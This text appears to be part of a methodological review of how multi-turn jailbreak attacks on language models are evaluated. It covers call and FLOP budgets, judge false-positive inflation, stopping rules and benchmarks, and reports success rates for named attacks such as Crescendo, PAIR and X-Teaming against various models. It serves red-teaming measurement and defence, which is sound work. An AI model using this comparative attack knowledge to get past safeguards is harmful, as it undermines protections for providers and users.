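Suppose the budget is 20 target calls per behaviour and the attacker makes no retries. The attacker can hold two ten-turn conversations, hold four five-turn conversations, or send 20 single messages. If each message and its reply total 600 tokens, all three options produce 12,000 tokens of new text.

The amount the target has to read is very different. Before it answers in turn $t$, it goes through the $t-1$ earlier exchanges again. Over a conversation of ten turns, this adds up to

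$$600 \times (0+1+2+\dots+9) = 27{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

With ten separate single-turn messages, the target has no history to reprocess. In a conversation of $T$ turns with $h$ tokens per exchange, it reprocesses a total of $hT(T-1)/2$ tokens of history, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples that total.

| Use of 20 target calls | Fresh starts | New tokens | Reread tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
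| 20 single messages | 20 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Four five-turn conversations | 4 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Two ten-turn conversations | 2 | 12,000 | 54,000 |

Even within one conversation, the number of tokens the target processes per retry varies. Each retry counts as one target call, but the target has to reprocess 5,400 tokens of earlier conversation for a retry in the tenth turn and none for a retry in the first.

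The three uses are also different kinds of search. Twenty single messages give the attacker 20 nearly independent chances, while two long conversations give it two chances to build up context. A target that is weak against one may resist the other, so "20 target calls" is an incomplete description of the test unless the paper also states how the attacker could divide them.

### Ten interactions instead of fifty

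Zhang and colleagues measured how much the budget matters by running their five attacks twice on the same 159 behaviours and four targets. In the first setting, each attack kept the search rules from its original paper, with a limit of 50 interactions per behaviour. In the second, every attack had at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, and could not restart. Conversations had at most five turns in both settings. The table shows the ASR in percent with the larger budget, then with the smaller one.

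| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 → 79.3 | 24.1 → 24.8 | 72.3 → 73.0 | 61.0 → 57.9 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 → 80.5 | 81.1 → 45.9 | 97.5 → 84.3 | 83.7 → 62.9 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 → 30.8 | 35.2 → 15.1 | 59.8 → 23.9 | 52.2 → 25.2 |
| FITD | 86.8 → 79.3 | 71.1 → 65.4 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 93.1 → 88.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 → 71.7 | 56.6 → 31.8 | 89.9 → 69.2 | 76.6 → 45.3 |

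ASR fell sharply for X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, which both restart with a new plan when one fails. X-Teaming's fell by 31 points on Llama 3 8B. Crescendo's ASR hardly changed. On GPT-4o it rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, but that is a difference of eight behaviours out of 159, which chance could easily produce. Crescendo's retry limit had also dropped from ten per turn to three, so the second run wasn't simply the first one stopped sooner.

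Which attack ranks higher depends on the budget, so a researcher could publish either ranking in good faith. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming was 14 points ahead of Crescendo with the larger budget and 8 points behind with the smaller one, although the same judge scored both.

For a reference attacker, the budget's effect on comparisons between targets matters more. Under Chain of Attack with 50 interactions, GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B look about equally weak, with attack success rates of 81% and 84%. With ten interactions, the rates are 17 points apart, at 46% and 63%. A generous budget gives the attacker time to succeed on most behaviours against either target, which hides the difference between them. A budget that is too small would also hide differences, because every target would score close to zero.

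The lower interaction limit may not be the only cause of these drops, because other limits changed with it. X-Teaming went from ten strategies to one, and Chain of Attack from three candidate plans to one. With a single strategy, an attack might have done little better with 50 interactions than with ten.

### Target calls as the common unit

*Fair ASR*, by He and colleagues, makes target calls the main budget for comparing attacks. Its success rate, ASR@$B$, is the usual ASR with at most $B$ target calls for each behaviour. For $n$ behaviours, the second measure, average target calls, is

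$$\mathrm{ATC}_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(B)$$

where $c_i(B)$ is the number of the first successful call for behaviour $i$, or $B$ if none succeeded. It follows from the definitions that

$$\mathrm{ATC}_B = \sum_{b=0}^{B-1}\left(1-\mathrm{ASR@}b\right)$$

with ASR@0 equal to zero, so the average summarises how quickly the success rate rises as the budget grows. It also depends on $B$, because each failure counts as $B$ calls. PAIR, for instance, had an average of 78.8 calls against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a budget of 100. Its ASR was 30.5%, so failures alone contributed 69.5 of those 78.8 calls. When PAIR did succeed, it needed only about 30 calls on average.

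He and colleagues give three reasons for measuring the budget in target calls. Every attack on a closed model has to call the target, but not every attack uses an attacker model or an extra judge. Access to the target is also scarce, since providers limit the rate of requests and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious ones. Finally, anyone can count calls, but outsiders can only estimate the computation inside a commercial model.

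Refusals and blocked responses count toward the call budget, as do the replies an attack collects during warm-up. A batch request for ten samples counts as ten calls.

With these rules in place, the ranking of attacks still depended on the budget. TAP uses an attacker model to grow and prune a tree of candidate prompts, while Best-of-N keeps sending randomly altered copies of the request. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% with five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% with 100 calls. The second gap is much less clear than the first on 200 behaviours, but the same reversal appears in the average over five targets on JailbreakBench. The ranking did not reverse on GPT-4o, where TAP still led by 85% to 54.5% after 100 calls.

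A limit on target calls does not limit how often an attack calls its own attacker model. ReNeLLM, the rewriting attack that did best in *Fair ASR*, reached 60% on Llama 3.1 8B with a single target call per behaviour. But it first called its attacker model about 17 times on average, because it rewrites each prompt until a filter accepts it. PAIR needed 13 target calls to reach 60% but only about seven attacker calls. *Fair ASR* reports the two counts separately because neither attack needs fewer calls of both kinds.

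### Counting computation instead

A single measure of total effort would avoid the need to report two counts, and *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes FLOPs. It compares two hypothetical models, one that complies with a harmful request immediately and one that refuses nine times before complying. With ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%. The average number of target calls (1 and 10) would also distinguish them, so the stronger argument for FLOPs is that some steps of an attack take far more compute than others.

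They estimate the cost of running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens as $2NL$ operations. One step of PAIR then costs

$$2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J + 2N_A L_A$$

for the target's reply, the judge and the attacker model respectively. A step of GCG costs much more, because it tests 128 candidate strings on the target and also computes a gradient. On a base model without safety training, PAIR, GCG and a simple template attack all reached 100% within ten steps. But to get to 50%, GCG used about 59 trillion operations per behaviour, PAIR 11 trillion and the templates 9 trillion.

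For conversations, this formula leaves out something important. $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the target's reply and doesn't include the history it reads. In the example with 20 target calls, a target with 8 billion parameters would process 12,000 tokens for the single messages and 66,000 for the two long conversations, or about 190 and 1,060 trillion operations. If we charged only for replies, the two would cost the same. (Providers often cache the part of a conversation they have already processed, which would make the real difference smaller.)

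Using FLOPs as the limit would also make comparisons between targets harder to interpret. When Ehghaghi and colleagues switched the target from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to one with 7 billion, the template attack's success after ten steps fell only from 99% to 94%. The computation needed to reach 50% success nearly tripled, partly because a bigger model needs more operations for every reply. A fixed FLOP limit would therefore give an attacker fewer attempts against a bigger target, making that target look more robust. When the target is a commercial model, the provider performs that computation instead of the attacker.

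A spending limit also allows different numbers of attempts in different studies. One dollar pays for more attempts against a cheap target than an expensive one, and a provider can change its prices before anyone repeats the test.

Neither FLOPs nor target calls include work done before the test. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), an earlier proposal for counting FLOPs, observes that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a table would count as a zero-FLOP attack. Training is also left out. The small model in *Not All Turns Matter* learned from many conversations with its training targets, but its test-time budget includes none of those calls. A reference attacker's budget can omit preparation because it is the same for everyone who uses that attacker, but the omission is harder to justify when comparing different attacks.

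FLOPs are still worth reporting. Ranking targets at a single budget can mislead, as one of Ehghaghi and colleagues' comparisons shows. They ran PAIR against Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. The original model was more robust when the attack used little computation, but the order switched as computation increased. After ten steps, the attack had succeeded on 98% of behaviours against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version.

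### Extending target-call budgets to conversations

*Fair ASR* does not yet cover multi-turn attacks, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Extending it would first require deciding whether a call with a long history counts the same as a call with none. Their reasons for using target calls suggest that it should, since each call exposes the attacker to detection once, whatever its length, and anyone can count the calls. Tokens can go in a separate column, as attacker calls do now.

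A reference configuration would also have to specify whether restarts share one budget. Novikova and colleagues already count every retry as a call, but their limit of 20 calls applies to each run, and each behaviour gets five runs. For comparing studies, a limit per behaviour is clearer because researchers can't increase it by adding runs.

Some attacks also call the target outside the conversation. Chain of Attack makes an extra call to see how the target would reply without the conversation history, then compares the two replies to decide whether to move on. FITD tests its opening message on the target before the conversation begins. When Zhang and colleagues later split the attacks into parts to recombine them, they removed FITD's check because it contacted the target outside their framework. If researchers count only the replies inside the main loop, such attacks gain information from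 calls that don't count against their budget. The budget rules in *Fair ASR* would cover these calls, provided the software sits between the attacker and the target and counts every call.

Finally, the extension would need a rule for how an attack divides its calls among conversations. Without a limit on turns, one attack could use 20 calls to send 20 single messages, while another could use them all in one very long conversation. That may be acceptable when researchers compare attacks, because choosing how to use the calls is part of what makes an attack effective. When they compare targets, the same rule has to apply to all of them.

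### Conversations against repeated single messages

*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of safety evaluations, recommends fixing either the attack budget or the success rate when comparing attacks. Researchers then compare either success rates at the fixed budget or the budget each attack needed to reach the fixed success rate, as in the example of ReNeLLM and PAIR at 60%. Fixing the success rate fails when an attack never reaches it. PAIR reached only 42% against one of Ehghaghi and colleagues' models, so they had to record the budget it needed to reach 50% as infinite.

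Beyer and colleagues allow an exception when one attack is better in every respect. Novikova and colleagues' results on GPT-4o come close to this. Their attack succeeded on 24% of HarmBench behaviours in one run of up to 20 calls. The best older attack succeeded on 16%, even though it had a larger budget of five runs and up to 100 calls in total.

Many comparisons between multi-turn and single-turn attacks meet neither condition. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns and 35% for single-turn attempts, and attributes the gap to the attacker's ability to adapt during the conversation. But five turns also produce five replies. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, or somewhat less often if behaviours differ in difficulty. So these numbers can't show that the conversation helped, because the single-turn attack got only one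 attempt.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* that multi-turn attacks do roughly as well as resampling single-turn attacks once retries are counted. If that holds generally, a multi-turn attack success rate mostly measures how many attempts the attacker had.

Some of the results in *Not All Turns Matter* fit this finding. Averaged over three targets and three test sets, its three single-turn attacks reached 20% to 41%, and the four multi-turn attacks without special training reached 22% to 38%. The multi-turn attacks had no overall advantage, despite using GPT-4o. The paper also tested how much the earlier turns contributed to successful attacks by deleting one turn at a time and regenerating the last reply, which was still harmful in 53% of cases.

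The averages hide large differences between targets, though. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the best single-turn attack beat every untrained multi-turn attack. Against gpt-oss-20b, no single-turn attack got above 6% on any test set, while two of the multi-turn attacks got between 27% and 41%. The attacks used different numbers of target calls and different attacker models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but closing a gap that size would take a lot of resampling. The specially trained multi-turn attackers averaged 65% or more. A single-turn attacker trained by reinforcement learning averaged 26%, which suggests that training alone doesn't explain the multi-turn attackers' lead.

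*MultiBreak* (2026) also found that multi-turn conversations succeed more often than single adversarial prompts, and that six-turn conversations outperform single prompts in the harm categories where single prompts had the lowest success rates. But it compared one conversation with one prompt and grouped conversations by the number of turns a successful jailbreak had needed, and neither choice equalises the number of target calls.

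Yang and colleagues' result therefore seems to hold for only some attacks and targets. Researchers can check whether it holds for theirs by running a single-message attack with the same total number of target calls. If the two attacks' success rates are close, the study has measured resistance to repeated attempts, and researchers shouldn't describe the result as a weakness specific to conversations.

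### Limits for a reference attacker

The most important limit is the total number of target calls per behaviour, including retries, restarts and side calls. Twenty is a reasonable choice. Novikova and colleagues used it for each run, and He and colleagues used it to test GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues used it to run CrescendoX, their recombined attack, against 21 targets. Success rates ranged from 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99% for Ministral 3 8B, so current targets still differ clearly when a strong attacker has 20 calls.

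A limit on calls needs a limit on turns as well, because the attacker could otherwise spend the calls on conversations of any length. Zhang and colleagues allowed five turns with three retries each and no restarts, so one conversation could use at most 5 × 4 = 20 calls, which was their overall limit. But an attack that needed no retries had to stop after five calls, even if it had failed. A target that refused often could therefore receive up to four times as many messages as one that gave polite but useless answers. Letting the attacker restart until it has used all 20 calls would remove this difference, but the reference configuration would then need to specify whether the attacker carries information from one conversation to the next.

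The attacker's and the target's messages also need length limits. *Fair ASR* allows ordinary targets 1,024 tokens per reply and reasoning models 3,072, since reasoning models use some of their tokens before they start to answer. A limit that is too low can cut off a reply before the harmful part, making the target look safer than it is.

Attacker calls need a limit only where the attacker could loop indefinitely, as in ReNeLLM's rewriting, which He and colleagues capped at ten rewrites per prompt. If an attacker model refuses to write a message, the configuration could similarly let it retry a fixed number of times without using up a target call, so that its refusals don't count in the target's favour. Otherwise, the fixed procedure determines how much the attacker computes, and a paper can report the average number of attacker calls and tokens.

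Studies should also report FLOPs and money spent, but should not use either to limit the attacker, because the same limit would allow different numbers of attempts against different targets. The software should also record the call on which the attack first succeeded for each behaviour, so readers can plot success against budget instead of relying on the result at 20 calls.

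## Fixing the success test and the stopping rule

To record the call on which an attack first succeeded, the software needs a judge to tell success from failure. In many studies, one judge does this during the conversation, and its verdict both ends the attack and counts toward the ASR. A reference attacker can instead use an in-loop judge to evaluate each reply as it arrives and steer the attack, and a final judge to score the saved replies afterwards.

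The in-loop judge affects the course of the conversation as well as the count. In Zhang and colleagues' version of Crescendo, the attack retries a message if the judge gives the reply 1 out of 5, and otherwise moves to the next turn. X-Teaming moves on only when a reply's score beats the best so far. If one judge gives a 2 where another gives a 1, the same attacker model will send different messages to the same target. Hiding the scores from the attacker model, as Owiredu-Ashley did, removes only some of this influence, because the conversation still ended once two of the three judges gave a reply at least 4 out of 5.

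### When an attack ends and which reply counts

Li and colleagues' criterion, that the judge's score must reach a threshold $\tau$ within $N$ turns, also specifies what the judge reads. An extraction function $\Omega$ selects an output $O_t$ from the conversation history $\mathcal{H}_t$, and the judge $\mathcal{J}$ scores it against the attacker's objective $T$:

$$O_t = \Omega(\mathcal{H}_t), \qquad s_t = \mathcal{J}(O_t, T)$$

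The attack ends at the first turn that reaches the threshold. In the simplest case $\Omega$ returns the target's latest reply, but it can also combine several replies. Owiredu-Ashley's judges read only the latest reply, so they could miss a harmful answer that the target gave in parts over several turns.

Stopping at the first success is only one of the rules in use.

| Rule | Which reply counts | Main risk |
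|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first reply above the threshold | That reply | Every extra reply gives the judge another chance to err |
| Run for a fixed number of turns | The last reply, or any reply | The last reply may be a refusal that follows a success |
| Generate many replies and keep the highest-scoring one | The selected reply | Selection favours replies that the scorer overrates |
| Let the attacker model decide when to stop | The last reply | The attacker may stop too early or too late |
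| Give up after repeated refusals | None | A stuck attacker makes the target look robust |

Owiredu-Ashley's test combined two of these, with a limit of ten rounds. It stopped at the first success, but also after two consecutive refusals by the attacker model, so a fault in the attacker could end a conversation before the target had received a full attack.

Counting a success on any reply, rather than only on the last, can raise the measured success rate by 20 percentage points. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested SEMA, an older attacker that always sends seven prepared messages, against the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When any reply could count, SEMA succeeded on 74.8% of the requests in AdvBench, a public test set. When only the last reply counted, no attacker with a prepared plan got above 54.8%. Some of that gap is probably real, because a target can comply on turn three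 and refuse by turn seven. Some of it may be judge error, because a judge that scores seven replies instead of one has more chances to make a mistake.

Counting success on any reply also favours longer conversations. The paper's new attacker, also called SEMA-Auto, averages 2.7 turns on AdvBench. Over five targets, SEMA scores 88.6% against its 87.0% when any of the first ten turns counts, but 82.2% against 85.1% when only the first three do. Still, someone who gets harmful information on turn three still has it if the target refuses later. Counting any reply fits that threat better, provided the turn budget is fixed and the judge's errors are controlled.

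SEMA-Auto needs no in-loop judge during the test, because the attacker model itself outputs a decision to continue or stop before each message after the first. It still depends on a judge's standard, because it was trained to stop when a reply scored at least 0.9 on a measure computed with GPT-4.1. Storing the stopping rule with the weights would be convenient for a reference attacker, but changing the threshold would require retraining the model. The training is also delicate, since attackers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning either always stopped after one turn or never stopped.

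### How repeated checking inflates success

Suppose a target never gives harmful help, and a judge wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of its harmless replies. If the errors are independent and the attack stops at the first success, the chance of a false success within $m$ checks is

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

This is the formula for repeated attempts again, with the judge's mistakes in place of the target's.

| Harmless replies wrongly passed | 1 check | 10 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
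|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

A judge that misjudges one in fifty harmless replies would therefore give this perfectly robust target an ASR of 18% after ten checks and 64% after fifty. With a budget of 20 target calls, the ASR would be 33%.

Real errors are not independent. A judge may misclassify nearly every reply about one behaviour and none about another, and such concentrated errors produce fewer false successes than the table shows. An attacker that uses the judge's scores increases false successes, because it tends to find replies that the judge overrates.

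*ATTCK-R* (2026) uses one judge to decide both whether an attack has succeeded and when to stop, and estimates the judge's false-positive rate at about 12%. The paper argues that conversations make the result more robust because successful attacks require sustained violations over an average of four to five turns. That would be true if the test required several violations, but if one positive verdict were enough, a 12% error rate per reply would produce a false success in 47% of harmless five-turn conversations.

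*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from five attacks on four open models. The paper reports that people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request in this study, benefited especially from false positives. In one comparison it had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that were truly harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

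### What a separate final judge repairs

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models. A fast scorer steered the attacks as they ran and decided when to stop them. Five separate judge models from different companies then reviewed every reply the scorer had flagged, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of the five judged it one.

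The share of flagged successes that survived ranged from 15.5%, for PAIR against Opus 4.8, to 93.8%, for TAP against Fable 5.1. Relying on the in-loop scorer would have inflated the first ASR more than sixfold and hardly changed the second. PAIR's low survival rate fits the arithmetic above, since it could run twelve rounds in eight parallel streams, giving the scorer up to 96 chances to make an error. But the number of checks doesn't fully explain the differences, because only about 55% of flagged successes survived for a single-message attack against Opus 4.8, roughly the same as for TAP. The scorer also matters, and it was not the same in every run. The attacker model scored its own results in the TAP run against Fable 5.1, while a different model did the scoring in the earlier runs.

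A final judge can reject a false success, but by then the attack has stopped and its remaining calls are never made. Suppose a target would fail on the fifteenth call, and the in-loop judge wrongly passes 2% of harmless replies. There is a 25% chance that a false alarm stops the attack during the first 14 calls. The final judge then correctly rejects the flagged reply, and the study wrongly records the target as having resisted. Franco also points out that the panel never sees a real success that the in-loop scorer missed.

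A final judge removes more false successes when it doesn't repeat the in-loop judge's mistakes. In this example, the in-loop judge wrongly flags 33% of behaviours as successes over 20 calls on a perfectly robust target. If the final judge also has a 2% error rate and its errors are independent, it passes 2% of those flagged replies, and the ASR is 0.7%. If it shares half of the in-loop judge's mistakes, it passes 50% of them, and the ASR is 17%.

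*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its judges shared many of their errors. Three of the four judges were right on 51% to 59% of replies overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. On some behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

These judges' overall accuracy was close to that of a coin flip, on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, all of which another judge had already flagged. The test left out the plain refusals that nearly any judge gets right, so the result doesn't show that judges are this inaccurate across a whole experiment. But it does apply directly to a final judge that reads only flagged replies, because those replies are selected in much the same way.

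Using the same judge again is even weaker. It can catch random errors, which *SEMA-Auto* notes occur even at a temperature of zero, but it will repeat systematic ones. The scorer and judge for Generation Exploitation, the attack with 392 replies per request, were separate models trained in the same way on different data. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran that experiment, selecting replies with the scorer instead of the judge lowered the ASR only modestly. This could mean that most of the successes were real, or that the two models made the same errors.

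### Three judges in MT-JailBench

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the judge affects the published attacks. They first scored each attack with its own judge, then counted a success only if three judges agreed. Two of these give yes-or-no verdicts and come from Chain of Attack and FITD. The third uses a five-point scale, and Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming all used it as their own judge. With the larger budget, the attack success rates in percent were:

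| Attack | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 19.0 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 49.1 | 81.1 | 20.8 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 17.6 | 71.1 | 12.0 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 37.7 |

FITD fell from third place to last on GPT-4o, and Chain of Attack, the only other attack that came with a yes-or-no judge, lost its lead.

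When Zhang and colleagues applied each judge separately, FITD's ASR under Chain of Attack's judge was less than half its ASR under its own judge, although the two judges generally produced similar rates for the other attacks. They suggest that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to it. The stopping rule is another possible explanation. If a FITD run ends as soon as its own judge accepts a reply, the results are selected for that judge's false positives but not for the other judge's. Running FITD with a different judge in the loop would show which explanation is right.

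FITD's 17.6% may also be too low because of early stops, since a run wrongly judged successful would have ended before using its remaining calls. Its rate under all three judges on GPT-4o was also 17.6% with the smaller budget, as one would expect if most runs ended before they could use the extra calls.

The judges also changed the comparison between targets. GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B had looked about equally weak under Chain of Attack with the larger budget, but their attack success rates were 21% and 42% once all three judges had to agree. Both the larger budget and Chain of Attack's lenient judge had therefore hidden the difference between them.

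With both the budget and the judges fixed, the ranking was:

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | FITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 59.8 | 44.7 | 19.5 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 25.2 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5 | 59.1 | 40.3 | 17.6 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 18.9 | 22.6 |

Crescendo ranks first on three targets, and X-Teaming ranks first on GPT-5. Chain of Attack ranks third on all four targets, although it had the highest published-style score on GPT-4o.

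This comparison is much fairer than the original, but the three judges are not fully independent. All of them were GPT-4o with different instructions, so all three could make the same mistake. GPT-4o was also one of the targets, so it judged its own replies. Requiring unanimity also discards every real success that any one judge misses, so the lower numbers aren't necessarily more accurate.

### How one judge can favour one target

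Using the same judge for every target seems to make the comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues show why it may not. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. For one reply per behaviour, the expected ASR is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

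In their example, two targets both have a true success rate of 0.5, but their measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge errs differently on each. If the first target's true rate rose to 0.6, its measured rate would be only $0.76 \times 0.6 + 0.16 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, so it would still look safer than the second target despite being weaker.

Franco argues that an identical panel shifts all rates in the same direction and leaves the gaps between models intact. The formula doesn't support this. Even if the panel's error rates are the same for every target, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

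$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$$

so the measured gap is smaller than the true one unless the judge is perfect. If the error rates differ between targets, the order can change. Franco's own results show how sensitive the order is to the verdicts. Opus 4.8 looked weaker than Fable 5.1 when one vote out of five was enough, at 10.4% against 9.9%, but much stronger when success needed four votes, at 5.8% against 8.2%. (Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacker model, so this comparison was not clean to begin with.) Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold.

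Changing the judge can also change which target appears more robust. In one set of experiments, *SEMA-Auto* trained a separate attacker against each of several targets and allowed ten attempts per behaviour. The attack success rate was 99.4% for gpt-oss-120b and 91.8% for GPT-5.4 under one judge, but 59.7% and 62.9% under another.

Judges' error rates are likely to differ between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge correctly labelled 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. A judge is also more likely to misread a long, harmless discussion of the topic than a one-sentence refusal.

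Repeated checking makes these differences larger. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of one target's harmless replies as successes and 2% of another's, the false success rates after 20 checks are 18% and 33%, a gap of 15 percentage points even if both targets are perfectly robust.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of replies from each target and estimate the judge's error rates separately. Rearranging the formula gives a corrected rate:

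$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For a multi-turn attack, TPR and FPR have to describe the judge's verdicts on whole behaviours, after all the checks, because error rates for single replies don't include the errors that accumulate over repeated checks. The correction also becomes unstable when the two rates are close, so it can't give a reliable estimate if the judge is little better than chance.

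### Choices for a reference configuration

Like the attacker model, the in-loop judge needs archived weights, exact instructions and fixed sampling settings. Replacing it changes the conversations, so every target would have to be retested. The final judge is easier to replace, because a laboratory that saves every reply can run a better judge on the old conversations years later without querying the targets again. The final judge should come from a different model family than the in-loop judge and should not be one of the targets.

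A score threshold is hard to interpret without the wording of its scale. A 4 on Zhang and colleagues' five-point scale is prohibited content that doesn't directly fulfil the request, while a 4 on Owiredu-Ashley's is specific and mostly usable help. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a 3, defined as partial compliance with caveats, as harmful, but Owiredu-Ashley did not count a 3 as a success. The configuration should include the full scale and, if a panel judges the responses, the number of votes required.

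It must also state whether the judge reads one reply or the whole conversation, and whether any turn can count or only the last. For a reference attacker, any turn should count, and the final judge should read each flagged reply in full, along with the conversation that led to it. About a fifth of the replies that Franco's panel confirmed began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing. In the sample Franco read, most of these went on to supply the harmful content, so a judge that saw only the opening would have got them wrong.

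The safest stopping rule is to use all 20 calls, whatever the in-loop judge decides. After a flagged reply, the attacker starts a new conversation, and the final judge reads all the flagged replies once the calls run out. A false alarm then ends one conversation instead of the whole attack. The final judge should also read a random sample of unflagged replies, to estimate how many successes the in-loop judge missed. This rule uses more calls on weak targets, where an attack that stopped at the first success might have needed only two or three. A laboratory that can't afford the extra calls could stop after a fixed number of flagged replies, such as three, provided the number is the same for every target.

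## What existing benchmarks and toolkits hold fixed

Several groups publish shared jailbreak tests, so a laboratory doesn't have to choose its behaviours, attacker, budget and judge from scratch. Most of these tests fix the behaviours and the judge. They usually either let the user choose the attacker or supply a list of prompts written in advance. Few include multi-turn conversations.

### The two benchmarks from 2024

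*HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika et al., combined a set of harmful behaviours with 18 automated attack methods and initial results for 33 models, all using single messages. Later studies by Zhang et al., Novikova et al. and He et al. reused its behaviours but made their own choices about the attacker.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) models its leaderboard on RobustBench, which ranks image classifiers. It fixes 100 behaviours, the targets' system prompts and sampling settings, five defences and a judge (Llama 3 70B with a set prompt). It deliberately does not standardise attacks, because a good attack adapts to the defence and so differs between defences. Anyone can submit an attack with any settings. A submission consists of the finished prompts and a record of the settings that produced them.

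This sets no limit on the attacker's budget. Against Vicuna, one attack reached an 89% success rate with an average of two queries per behaviour, while GCG reached 80% with 256,000. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the two-query figure excludes the work of developing the first attack's starting template.

The benchmark's baseline run of PAIR specifies most of what a second laboratory would need to repeat it. The attacker was Mixtral at a temperature of 1, with 30 parallel streams of up to three rounds each, so it made at most 90 calls to the target. Against Llama 2, it never succeeded and used 88 calls on average. But these settings apply only to that baseline, and the next user of the benchmark can pick others.

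JailbreakBench archives successful prompts, which is enough to repeat a single-message attack on another target. It wouldn't be enough for a conversation, because the new target's replies will differ and the saved second message may no longer follow from them. A multi-turn benchmark could, however, adopt unchanged JailbreakBench's rule that submitted attacks may not use the benchmark's judge, which keeps the final judge separate from any judge the attack uses while it runs.

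### Reimplementing the attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to read a jailbreak paper and write a working version of its attack, in 28 minutes on average. Across the 30 attacks reproduced this way, the ASR was on average 0.26 percentage points above the published one.

That average makes the match look closer than it is, because overshoots and undershoots cancel. Individual reproductions ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, with an average absolute gap of 5.7 points. Another agent also tried to repair reproductions that fell more than 10 points short, but not those that overshot. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the repairs cut the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6, enough to raise the average over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points.

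Five of the 30 attacks are multi-turn, and all five came within five points of their published rates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because four of the five had published rates of at least 95% against GPT-4o, and a rather different attacker might have scored the same on such a vulnerable target.

Fang and colleagues tested whether papers describe their attackers completely by reproducing five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The code raised the average ASR from 66.5% to 86.3%. For GTA, one of the multi-turn attacks, it added 48.6 percentage points, so a laboratory working only from the paper would have built an attacker about half as successful. The code mostly supplied small details missing from the papers, such as default settings and output formats.

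Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks against ten targets, using AdvBench behaviours and GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o was also a target, so it judged its own replies. Each attack kept the parameters from its original paper, so the budgets differ. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 45.0% for attacks that sample many candidates. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, at 26.8% and 50.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that attackers can learn more from some models' refusals than from others'. That could be right, but showing it would require equal budgets.

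*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, lets the user set the attack budget and logs the queries, elapsed time and FLOPs for each run. It separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling replies to it, which would have exposed the mismatch between Generation Exploitation and GCG. It also evaluates every step of an attack, so a user can see the result at any smaller budget. The toolbox implements twelve attacks on open-weight models, including two multi-turn ones, Crescendo and ActorAttack.

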